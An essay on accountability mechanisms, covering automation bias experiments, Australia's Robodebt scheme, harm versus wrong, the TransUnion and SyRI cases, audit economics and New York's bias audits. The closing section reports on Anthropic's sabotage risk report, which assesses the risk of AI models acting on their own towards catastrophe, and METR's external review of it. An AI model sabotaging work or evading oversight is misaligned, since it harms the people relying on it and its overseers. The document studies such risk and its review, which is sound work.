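Psychologists have studied how accountability affects judgement for decades, typically by telling some participants that they will have to justify their judgements to somebody and letting others answer privately. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews this research to find out when accountability reduces biases, when it makes no difference and when it makes them worse. People are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask.

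Few real arrangements meet all the conditions under which accountability improves judgement. Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve it. People who know what their audience wants tend to shift their views towards it, and some shift back once the audience has gone. People who have already committed themselves mostly look for reasons why they were right. At the benefits office, an appeal reaches the official after she has signed the refusal, when she has most reason to defend it. An unannounced check on files she has yet to decide, by a reviewer whose opinions she doesn't know, would come closer to meeting the conditions.

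Accountability can also change which mistakes people make without reducing how many they make. Tetlock and Mellers's *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* discusses intelligence analysts who must judge from ambiguous evidence whether a country is developing nuclear weapons. However strong the pressure on them, analysts will make some errors, because the evidence about countries that are developing weapons can resemble the evidence about countries that are not. Pressure to avoid missing weapons programmes leads to more false alarms. Similarly, an official whose managers blame her only for overpayments can protect herself by refusing doubtful claims, and the people she wrongly refuses don't get the money they are owed.

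Tetlock and Mellers also argue that judging people by their process can turn into box-ticking, while judging them by their results encourages them to manipulate those results. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they changed the timing of shipments and paid early for services, at a cost to the company.

Professionals respond to social pressure as well. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) had staff from several advertising agencies simulate a meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over information that was more accurate. Most of what psychologists know about accountability still comes from experiments rather than workplaces. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska,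 Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2019) summarised 266 experiments, but it covers work only up to 2016, before today's AI tools existed.

A smaller group of studies examines people who, like the official, use automated aids. In *Automation*, Skitka had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, half of them with a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. The computer gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the computer missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the computer gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew that their other instruments were always right. But the students with the computer responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84, so removing the aid would have prevented one kind of error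 but increased the total.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested whether accountability could reduce both kinds of error. Students who had to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, relied less on the computer when it was wrong. This suggests that the effect depends on what people must account for. For example, an official who must account for how many claims she clears a day has little reason to question the software's income estimate.

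The result did not clearly extend to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on performance. Pilots may already expect to answer for their flying, in which case an experimenter's instruction would add little. Those who said they felt accountable did make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more inclined to feel that way.

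Later experiments offer some support for the student results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates used an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable to try to identify targets in a simulated combat task. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among participants who were accountable for their performance. León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021), in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, found that accountability made 40 people working alongside an AI system share more resources, which changed their conduct but did not necessarily reduce harm.

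These samples are small, and the aids in the flight and combat tasks were simpler than current AI models, which can give a plausible reason for a wrong recommendation. The evidence supports only the claim that accountability can make people check a machine's output if they must answer for accuracy and have another source to check it against. That is a weak basis for assuming that any given tribunal deters errors. The other three routes depend less on this assumption, because a tribunal can correct a refusal even if the official who signed it learns nothing.

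### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed many people while several forums failed to stop it. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used automated data-matching to reclaim welfare payments. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what she had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second half would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had truthfully reported no income. The government then made her disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

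When the Federal Court of Australia approved a Robodebt settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. The government had collected about A$751 million of that money from 381,000 people. It agreed to pay A$112 million under the settlement, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. Some of the harm was not financial. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, heard from two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts.

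The commission also found that departmental lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this use of averaging did not fit the legislation. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal to the level of the tribunal that published its decisions, so the ruling stayed unpublished, and the department went on using averages for another 32 months. Carney's ruling corrected one person's debt, but the department did not fix the fault for everyone else, and the consequences of losing such cases were too small to deter it.

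Missing accountability does not explain the whole loss. A public ruling in 2017 could not have prevented the debts the government had already raised, although it might have helped people recover their money sooner. But Robodebt does show a gap in the appeals calculation, which counts only what an appeal saves the person who brings it. Suppose the accurate office, with its 0.5% error rate, developed a fault that wrongly refused a third of applicants for three years. At £1,500 each, the people wrongly refused would lose £150 million. A tribunal that exposed the fault after one year, and whose ruling the office had to apply to everyone, would save £100 million. If the chance of such a fault starting in any given year were more than about one in sixty, the tribunal would be worth its £2 million on harm grounds alone.

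## Harms, wrongs and benefits

A tribunal that might stop another Robodebt is easy to defend without mentioning fairness or dignity. A harm minimiser might claim that every good reason for accountability is ultimately a reason to prevent harm. Whether this is true depends on what counts as harm, and most writers on algorithmic harm do not define it.

### Harm without wrong, and wrong without harm

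Nathalie Diberardino, Clair Baleshta and Luke Stark report in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* that those who do define harm usually borrow from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. He defined it as "the thwarting, setting back, or defeating of an interest". A person has an interest in something, such as her health or savings, if how it fares makes her better or worse off. To wrong her is to treat her unjustly, in a morally indefensible way.

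A person can be harmed without being wronged. Someone who attacks a stranger and gets hurt when the stranger fights back has been harmed but not wronged. The benefits office also harms people without wronging them. Suppose it refuses two claimants, one whose income is £1 below the limit and one whose income is £1 above it. Each goes without the same £1,500, and they probably need it equally badly, but the office has wronged only the one who qualified. A harm minimiser who counts the losses from wrong refusals but not from correct ones is already relying on a rule about who is entitled to the money. She can reply that the rule directs money to the people who need it most, so enforcing it reduces harm overall, even though this hardly justifies treating these two claimants differently.

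Wrongs without harm are harder to find. Diberardino and colleagues adapt an example from John Banja in which a qualified job seeker applies to two companies. Company A's hiring algorithm rejects her because she belongs to a protected group. She gladly accepts a job at Company B, and she disliked Company A so much that she would have turned down an offer from it anyway. They conclude that Company A wronged her without necessarily harming her. A harm minimiser might look for a hidden loss, such as a weaker position in negotiating her pay with Company B. But if Company B pays a fixed salary, she did not suffer that loss, and the discrimination seems no less objectionable.

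Their other example is less convincing. A hospital algorithm used the cost of people's care as a measure of how ill they were, which led it to favour white patients over Black patients for extra care. Diberardino and colleagues hold that the system also wronged the white patients, because it treated them unjustly even though they gained from it. It is hard to see what complaint a white patient has on her own behalf, though she could object on behalf of others. Feinberg himself thought that there are "few wrongs that are not to some extent harms".

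Diberardino and colleagues criticise other researchers for conflating harms and wrongs, including Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, whose *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (2023) describes harm as a *wrongful* setback to someone's interests. The criticism is a little unfair, because Feinberg also restricted the word to wrongful setbacks when he stated his harm principle. According to *Harm Principles*, that principle holds that the need to prevent harm to others is always an appropriate reason for coercive regulation, and Feinberg did not want it to cover injuries in self-defence. But the restricted definition does not help someone who wants to reduce every justification to harm, because she would need a theory of wrongs before she could identify any harms.

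A person who suffers a harm may have no claim on anyone, whereas a person who suffers a wrong usually does, so Diberardino and colleagues worry that talk of harm understates what companies owe. They advise against building a system if its designers can reasonably expect it to wrong people. Where a harm wrongs nobody, they recommend reducing it as far as possible, while accepting that any system will set back some interests. Someone who aimed only to minimise harm would have to weigh both wrongs and harms against benefits.

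### Worse off than when?

Feinberg's account is usually read as comparative, meaning that it measures harm against what would otherwise have happened, as the framework of Altman and colleagues does. A comparative account has a problem when one setback pre-empts another. Suppose the software wrongly refuses a claimant on Monday, but a prejudiced official would have refused her on Tuesday if the software had passed her claim. She is no worse off than she would have been without the software, so on the comparative account the software did not harm her. The official did not harm her either, because he never saw the claim. The account therefore implies that nobody harmed her, even though she is missing £1,500 that she was due. An office could use the same reasoning to defend a biased system by arguing that its staff are just as biased.

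Some philosophers avoid the problem by dropping the comparison. On a non-comparative account, an event harms someone if it puts her in a bad state, such as being unable to pay her rent. This gives the right answer about the claimant, but it excludes losses that leave people comfortable, such as a fraud that costs a millionaire half her fortune. Other philosophers define harm as the loss of certain basic goods. Cohen (2018), in *Harm*, reads Feinberg's own account as being about events of this general kind rather than the state a person ends up in. Cohen also holds that someone can feel hurt by a polite and honest discussion without being harmed by it.

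Defining harm in terms of interests has problems too. A claimant whom the office has refused many times may stop expecting anything and no longer feel a refusal as a loss, though anyone else would call it one. Another person may have a strong stake in something that seems trivial to everybody else. None of these accounts settles whether being refused without a hearing is a harm in itself, because none specifies whether a hearing counts as an interest or basic good.

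### The dilemma

Critics can use this openness against the claim that preventing harm is the only ground for an accountability mechanism. Their argument has six steps:

1. "Harm" has a narrow and a wide sense. Narrow harms are setbacks such as illness or lost income, which people can identify without deciding what anyone owes to anyone else. Wide harms also include indignity and loss of control over one's own affairs.
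2. In the narrow sense, some mechanisms have something in their favour even though they prevent no harm.
3. The claim is therefore false in the narrow sense.
4. In the wide sense, people can redescribe any reason for a mechanism as the prevention of some harm.
5. A claim that fits every possible reason does not exclude any.
6. The claim is therefore either false or empty.

Some researchers use "harm" in a wide sense. Metcalf and colleagues list "explanatory harms", which people experience when an automated decision about something as important as a job or medical treatment is opaque and hard to question. If the lack of an explanation is itself a harm, then explanations prevent harm by definition, whether or not they prevent anything else.

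The defender can either keep the narrow sense and deny step 2, or accept the wide sense and deny that it covers everything.

### An office that is never wrong

To illustrate step 2, suppose again that a benefits office is always right, but that this one gives no reasons and allows no appeal. Its income rules are sensible, and it refuses a woman whose income is above the limit. It tells her the date from which she would qualify, so reasons would not help her to plan. She is not upset, and the staff would be just as careful whether or not anyone was watching. But she doesn't know why the office refused her and has nobody to ask.

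Someone who counts only narrow harms must conclude that nothing is missing. They would refuse to spend £2 million a year on appeals, and many people might accept that. But they must also say there is no reason to give the woman a one-sentence explanation, even if it costs nothing to write. That is much harder to accept, and they can't defend it by pointing to cost.

People who think the office should explain itself must conclude that it wrongs the woman without making her worse off. They then need a theory of why people are owed reasons. The example supports explanations better than it supports appeal tribunals, because a hearing that could not change the result seems to be only for show.

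Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, similarly imagines AI that carries out every task flawlessly once someone has set its goals. In one of Yao's cases, a public agency sends an applicant a formally correct decision, but nobody she can reach can explain why the rule is as it is. Yao argues that flawless execution leaves open which goals the system should serve and who must answer for them. That is a good reason for a forum, but a harm minimiser can agree with it, since a badly chosen income limit could hurt thousands of people even if the software applied it perfectly. Yao also fears that people who never have to question decisions will lose the ability to do so, but a harm minimiser could count that predicted loss as a harm. The woman's case is a purer test because, by stipulation, the rules are good and there are no later effects.

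The example is also very artificial. Nobody has dealt with an office that is always right, and people's discomfort with the example may come from habits formed with offices that make mistakes. Knowing that an office was always right would require some way of checking it, so in practice a flawless office would probably need at least an audit.

### The harmless trespasser

A better-known example comes from Arthur Ripstein's *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006). Ripstein imagines someone who lets himself into another person's house while she is out and takes a nap in her bed. He damages nothing and leaves no trace, and she never finds out. Ripstein argues that the intruder still wrongs her, because it is up to her who uses her house. In his view, a narrow harm principle fails to account for a familiar class of wrongs that most liberals would want the law to prohibit. He proposes to replace it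 with a "sovereignty principle", which bases the limits of state power on each person's independence.

Neither the homeowner nor the refused claimant ends up worse off, and each could still complain about how someone treated her. But the homeowner already has a right to decide who sleeps in her bed, while the claimant's right to the office's reasons is what is in dispute. The nap is good evidence that harmless wrongs exist, but it takes a further argument to show that a benefits office wrongs a claimant by not giving its reasons.

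The defender replies that rules can prevent harm even when a particular breach does none. *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition* distinguishes the harm in the conduct a law forbids from the harm that forbidding it prevents. If strangers could lawfully nap in other people's homes, some would steal, and homeowners would feel less secure and spend more on locks. A law against all such visits prevents those harms, even though this intruder caused none.

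The same reasoning works well for appeals. Lawmakers cannot tell in advance which offices will be flawless, and if they exempted flawless offices, every office would have a reason to claim the exemption. A general right of appeal can therefore reduce harm even if one tribunal never finds an error. That reduction in harm probably justifies most of the appeal rights that anyone wants, without relying on the idea of harmless wrongs.

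The reply does less well at explaining whose complaint it is. If the homeowner learned about the nap, she would object that it was her bed, and probably not mention the effect of such naps on other people's security. A harm minimiser could treat her reaction as a useful attitude that helps keep the rule in force. The reply also depends on how hard it is to identify flawless offices. If an inspector could certify them easily and reliably, the case for making them hear appeals and explain their decisions would disappear.

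Both works on trespass are about criminal law, where the state needs a strong reason because it may punish people. Making an office write a letter is a much smaller imposition, so a reason too weak to justify a criminal offence might still justify requiring an explanation.

### Indignity as a setback

A defender who accepts the wide sense of harm can say that dignitary interests are real. People care about being treated with respect, and treatment that undermines their sense of worth can damage their lives as much as a loss of income. Cofone (2025), in *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy*, describes a "privacy fallacy", in which people call privacy important but think losing it matters only if something tangible follows, such as identity theft. He argues that privacy underpins dignity and autonomy, so a system that infers people's vulnerabilities to manipulate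 them does damage even if it costs them no money.

This reply does show that step 4 goes too far. The claim is not empty even on the wide view, because it still requires a reason to refer to a setback that some person would suffer. It therefore excludes punishing an official only because he deserves it, or making an agency file reports that help nobody only because filing reports is proper.

It is hard to say why the office offends against the woman's dignity by giving her no reasons. Humiliation cannot explain it, because in the example she does not feel humiliated. Perhaps the office treats her disrespectfully whatever she feels, but then we need to know why giving no reasons is disrespectful. The natural explanation is that she was entitled to them. In that case the office harms her because it wrongs her, and calling the result a harm adds nothing to the justification.

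A defender might still try to put a value on the interest and compare it with the cost of the tribunal. If there are 100,000 decisions a year and appeals cost £2 million, the tribunal would break even as long as being able to appeal was worth £20 to each claimant, even if no appeal succeeded. She could ask claimants what they would pay, but people applying for income support will name low figures because they have little money. If she corrects for this by deciding what the right to appeal *ought* to be worth, she is again relying on a view about what people are due. Harm minimisation was attractive partly because it offered a way to avoid disputes over such views.

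### Unsent alerts and secret risk models

Courts in the United States and the Netherlands have had to decide whether people can challenge a system that has not demonstrably harmed them.

*TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a US Supreme Court case, concerned a credit reporting agency that checked consumers against a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion compared only first and last names, so it marked thousands of law-abiding people as potential matches. Sergio Ramirez found out when a car dealer refused to sell him a car because his name was on a "terrorist list". He sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people, including himself.

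During the seven months at issue, TransUnion had sent businesses the credit reports of 1,853 of these people. The Court held that they had suffered a concrete harm similar to defamation and could sue TransUnion for careless matching. The other 6,332, more than three quarters of the class, could not sue, because their alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files. The Court compared such an alert to an insulting letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer. It added that a risk of future harm might support a request for an order to prevent the harm, but could not by itself support a claim for damages.

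The class also complained about how TransUnion had disclosed the alerts. When Ramirez asked for his file, the company sent a copy that did not mention the alert, then a letter that mentioned it but lacked the legally required summary of his rights. Only Ramirez could sue over these mailings. According to SCOTUSblog, the Court emphasised that no other class member had shown that they had even opened them. Apart from the question of who could sue, the missing summary looks like a failure of accountability, because people who don't know their rights can't use them.

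The decision concerns who may sue for damages in a federal court, and does not offer a general theory of accountability. The majority based it on the separation of powers, reasoning that if people who had suffered no harm could sue, private individuals would take over enforcement decisions that belong to the executive. The majority accepted that Congress can require companies to match names carefully, but left open why TransUnion should have that duty. The vote was five to four. Three other justices joined a dissent by Justice Thomas, whose argument the Federalist Society summarises as an appeal to the historical importance of injury to a private right.

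The Dutch case concerned SyRI, a system that linked records from different public bodies to look for benefit and tax fraud. It compared people's data with a secret risk model and could lead to a report marking someone as worth investigating. The authorities could keep the report for two years and did not have to tell the person about it. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect because the system was not transparent and verifiable enough.

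The claimants did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone, cost anyone money or discriminated against anyone. Both sides accepted that it interfered with private life, so the government had to show that the interference was proportionate. The government refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people could then adjust their behaviour, so the judges could not check its claims. They found a *risk* that the system would make biased connections, for example based on low socio-economic status or an immigrant background, but could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with it.

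A harm minimiser can accept much of this reasoning. The judges wanted transparency partly so that people could defend themselves against a report and outsiders could detect discrimination, both of which prevent harm. She would have more trouble with what they said about people whose data SyRI processed without producing a report. The authorities had to destroy those data within four weeks of the analysis, but the Hague District Court held that transparency was still required. These people were in much the same position as the 6,332 Americans whose alerts never left TransUnion's files.

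She might also have expected the judges to care more about whether SyRI worked. Privacy First, one of the organisations that brought the case, says the newspaper *de Volkskrant* revealed in 2019 that SyRI had not detected a single fraudster. A system that intrudes on people and catches nobody would fail any comparison of harms. But the judges rejected the claimants' argument that SyRI's poor results showed there was no pressing need for it. They ruled against the government because nobody could verify how the system worked.

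The two courts treated individual claimants more similarly than their results suggest. The Dutch judges refused to hear the claims of two writers who objected to SyRI but could not show a concrete link between their own lives and its data processing. Organisations that represented the general interest could sue without such a link. The 6,332 Americans failed for a different reason. They could prove that TransUnion had flagged them, but they lost because the court found no harm.

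### Benefits that nobody was missing

A simpler objection to the claim that harm is the only ground is that some mechanisms bring benefits beyond preventing harm. Suppose a review board questions the managers of the benefits office twice a year, and its questions lead them to redesign the application form so that it takes 20 minutes to complete instead of 50. With 100,000 applications a year, claimants save 50,000 hours. The old form was adequate, and nobody would have said it harmed them. The saving still counts in the board's favour, just as learning counted in favour of the Dutch agency boards that Bovens and colleagues studied.

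A harm minimiser could answer that a forgone benefit is a harm. Whether it is depends on the baseline:

- *What would otherwise have happened.* Without the board, claimants would be half an hour worse off than they would have been with it, so failing to set it up harms them. But then the office also harms every claimant by not giving her a free lunch. Harm becomes any shortfall from something better, and minimising it is just another name for maximising benefits.
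- *How things were before.* Claimants who keep the old form lose nothing they had, so the forgone improvement is not a harm. But a first-time applicant whom the office wrongly refuses is no poorer than she was before she applied. On this baseline the refusal does not harm her either, and the main argument for appeals collapses.
- *What people are entitled to.* The wrongly refused applicant has less than her entitlement and the person with the slow form does not, which gives the expected answer in both cases. It does so by building entitlements into the definition of harm, and someone could ask whether those entitlements include an explanation.

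The harm minimiser would do better to concede the point and count benefits alongside harms. Her position changes very little, because she can still weigh benefits against drawbacks and demand evidence that a mechanism works. She can also more easily defend a mechanism that improves a service people were already satisfied with. But counting benefits gives her no reason to offer an explanation to the woman at the office that is never wrong, since it would not benefit the woman either.

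## Assurance

Unlike the woman at the office that is never wrong, the manager who bought its software had to make a decision that depended on how the software worked. She had to choose between products she could not test herself, so she needed evidence about what each one could do, whether or not a bad choice would have hurt anybody.

Assurance is evidence that a system meets stated claims or standards. It is meant for outsiders, such as buyers, regulators or the people the system sorts and scores. An engineer at the software company learns something about the income estimates by testing them, but the manager has no assurance until someone gives her evidence she has reason to trust.

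### From information to consequences

After its 2023 request for comment, the US telecommunications agency NTIA set out a model of how assurance should work. Goodman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, describes accountability as a chain with three links:

1. *Information flow:* developers document their systems, disclose facts about them and give outsiders access.
2. *Independent evaluation:* outsiders use the information to audit a system, or to attack it in search of weaknesses, which is known as red-teaming.
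3. *Consequences:* courts, regulators and customers act on the results.

At the benefits office, the software company would let an auditor run its product on old claims and compare the estimates with payslips. If the estimates were poor, the ministry could cancel the contract and other offices could buy elsewhere. The auditor needs access to do this, and even a good audit changes little unless someone acts on it. The introduction to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) calls disclosure only an "accountability input", because its effect depends on liability rules, regulation and what customers can do with the information.

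NTIA distinguishes between substantiating a developer's claims and meeting baseline criteria for trustworthy AI. If a company advertises that its income estimates are right 80% of the time and proves this, it has substantiated its claim, even if 80% is far too low for deciding who gets income support.

Goodman's eight recommendations included guidelines for auditors, standard disclosures, research funding, registries of high-risk systems and assurance requirements for government contractors. The most demanding was that federal agencies should require independent evaluation of high-risk systems where needed. Several of the recommendations built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Congress has not passed a law to replace it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals for regulating the most capable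 models, and none was law in early December 2026.

### Knowing what one is buying

One of Goodman's aims is a market where purchasers "know what they are buying". People who rely on a system need to know what it does so they can decide well whether to buy it, which jobs to give it and how often to check its work. They need to know this even if the system would never cause any harm. This is the main argument for treating assurance as a separate justification for accountability.

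Suppose, with invented figures in thousands of pounds, that half of the income-checking systems on sale are good and half are useless. A good one is worth 100 to a benefits office. A useless one is worth 20, because it comes with some handy filing tools. Staff who buy it soon notice that it can't estimate incomes and go on checking them by hand, so no claimant suffers. Buyers cannot tell the two kinds apart before they pay, and will offer no more than the average value:

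½ × 100 + ½ × 20 = 60

Makers of good systems have higher costs and need at least 70, so they withdraw. Buyers then realise that only useless systems are left and cut their offers to 20. Each sale of a good system would have created a gain of 30, the difference between what it is worth to the office and what its maker needs. Those gains are lost. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described the same process in the market for used cars.

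Now suppose an auditor who is always right will test any system for 10. The maker of a good system needs 80 to cover the audit as well, and buyers will pay up to 100 for a system that has passed. Trade in good systems resumes, with a gain of 20 on each sale. Makers of useless systems don't pay for an audit they would fail, and they go on selling at 20 to buyers who know what they are getting. The audit is worth more than it costs, even though no one was at risk of harm at any point.

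The auditor can pass some useless systems, but not too many. Suppose that every maker applies and that she passes all the good systems and a share *q* of the useless ones. The average value of a certified system is then (100 + 20*q*) / (1 + *q*), which drops below 80 once *q* is more than a third. If she passed half of the useless systems, buyers would pay only about 73 for a certified system, and the makers of good systems would stay away.

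A harm minimiser who has agreed to count benefits as well as harms can accept all of this, because the example still justifies the audit by its results. To justify it by more than its results, a defender of assurance would have to argue that evidence can be valuable even when it changes no outcome.

The manager's purchase may be such a case, but the value of the evidence an audit would have given her seems to come from her duty to the ministry rather than from assurance itself. Suppose she buys a good system on a hunch, and it works so well that an audit would have made no difference. If the ministry asks why she spent public money on it, she can only say that it turned out well, which does not justify her choice at the time. This is a failing because she owes the ministry an account. A collector who bought the same software with her own money could gamble on it without letting anyone down.

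### Whether the value is borrowed

A more general objection is that the value of assurance seems to come from the standard the auditor checks. Proof that a system's manual has exactly 200 pages is worthless, because nobody needs the manual to be that long. Proof that a system can reliably pick out protesters in a crowd may even be harmful, if it persuades a repressive government to buy the system. If the standard is that a system harms nobody, assurance is valuable only because avoiding harm is valuable.

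The value of having evidence about whether a system meets a standard differs from the value of meeting it, although the objection is right that assurance is pointless when the standard is. Suppose two offices run the same accurate software and only one has had it audited. Both systems meet the standard equally well, but only the office with the audit has good grounds for telling its staff to stop double-checking every estimate. Evidence may also be extremely valuable when an audit proves that a system falls short of the standard.

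The standard does not have to concern harm either; in the market example it was usefulness. Assurance can therefore depend on other values without being an indirect way of preventing harm, though it is hard to see what value it would have if nobody had any use for the information. Anyone who defends an audit as assurance needs to be able to name the claim it tests and the people who need to know whether that claim is true.

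### New York City's bias audits

New York City has required assurance for some automated hiring and promotion tools since July 2023. Local Law 144 bars employers from using these tools unless they ensure that a bias audit has been done and give the required notices, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. An independent auditor must test each tool every year for differences by race and sex, and the employer must post a summary on its website.

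The main figure in these audits is the *impact ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might well be breaking others. Lawmakers relied on job seekers avoiding unfair tools and employers wanting better ones.

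In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for audit results five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, and employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways. Two companies could therefore use the same software and only one of them need an audit. An employer that posted nothing might have no tool the law covers, or might have an unfavourable audit that its lawyers preferred to keep private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because researchers cannot tell how many of the employers that posted nothing broke the law.

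In the market example, buyers could infer that a system without a certificate was useless, because any maker of a good one would have paid for the test. New York's job seekers can't draw a similar inference about an employer that publishes nothing, since there are so many innocent explanations. Employers also have a reason not to publish, because a bad ratio could invite a discrimination case that costs far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day for each violation.

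Nearly all the ratios that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8, which may reflect who chose to publish. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered a larger set of 44 reports containing 116 audits, 53% of which had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both findings can be true because an audit contains many ratios and counts towards the 53% if even one of them is below 0.8.

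Gerchick and colleagues doubted that either kind of figure is very informative. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose, in another invented example, that a tool selected 40 of the 100 applicants known to be Black, and that the most successful group had a selection rate of 50%. The published ratio would be 0.8. Suppose also that another 50 applicants did not state their race, and that all of them were Black. If the tool rejected them all, the true rate for Black applicants would be 40 / 150, or 27%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 90 / 150, or 60%. The true ratio could therefore be anything from 0.53 to 1.2.

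Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure allows for the missing applicants all belonging to one group, which they recognised is unlikely. When they assumed instead that missing applicants resemble the others, the share was 28%.

Some audits relied little on real applications. The city allows auditors to use test data if an employer has too few real applicants, and in at least one case a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to access an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues read reports from one auditor that passed tools on various standards, and they found no published case of it failing a tool.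 If an auditor never fails a tool, buyers learn as little from its certificates as they would from an auditor in the market example who passed every useless system.

An honest and arithmetically correct audit can mislead too. The city lets auditors pool data from several employers and different jobs, so a tool that disadvantages Black applicants for one job can look fair overall if it treats them better for another. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed about 4.2 million applications that the company pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all jobs, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers examined each job separately, they found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which attracted about a quarter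 of all applications from Black people.

The pooled figure might reassure a company that wants to know how pymetrics performs in general, but an applicant can't use it to find out how pymetrics performs for the job she wants. The data are from before the law took effect, so they don't show how many of New York's audits hide such differences. They do show that New York's rules would let auditors hide them.

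Employers have faced little pressure to do better. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025. That December, the State Comptroller reported on the department's first two years of enforcing the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three quarters of the calls never reached the department.

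The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a data analysis division under a new commissioner, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority.

The last link of Goodman's chain is weak elsewhere too. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify what happened after 1,060 incidents involving AI. Somebody acknowledged the problem in 54% of cases, but only 25% led to any remedy, 20% to any reform and 6% to compensation. The incidents came mainly from news reports, which could miss private settlements and unpublicised repairs, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

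### What auditing does to the records

Auditors often rely on records made by the people they are checking. In the market example, the auditor tested the product itself, and nobody could improve the result by preparing for her visit. In an office, demands for evidence can change how people work and what they write down.

In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) use the title term for the ways organisations rearrange their systems and work to produce records for accountability, and for the side effects of doing so. They adapted the idea from Philip Agre, who described in the 1990s how employers reorganised tasks so that computers could track them. At the benefits office, managers might divide claim handling into steps and make officials choose a code for each. An official with an unusual case then has to pick the nearest code, and she may learn which codes attract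 the fewest questions.

Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 thought the changes were good. Some said colleagues had become more careful. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One reported that people made mass changes to data so that it matched their performance targets, then reversed the changes after the audit.

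One answer can't show how common such tampering is, and the respondents, most of whom had five years' experience or less, were judging their own workplaces. The favourable majority also matters, since better records can improve an office even if no outsider reads them. Still, an auditor who accurately summarised the altered data would have given outsiders false assurance. She would do better to run the software on cases whose answers she already knew, because staff would find that much harder to prepare for.

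### Outside assessors at AI developers

Developers of the most capable AI models have begun letting outsiders check their safety claims, mostly under voluntary agreements. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. The company published the report with an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

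METR has since criticised Anthropic's evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on unpublished material from the company, concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. In an updated review, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to amend the public report.

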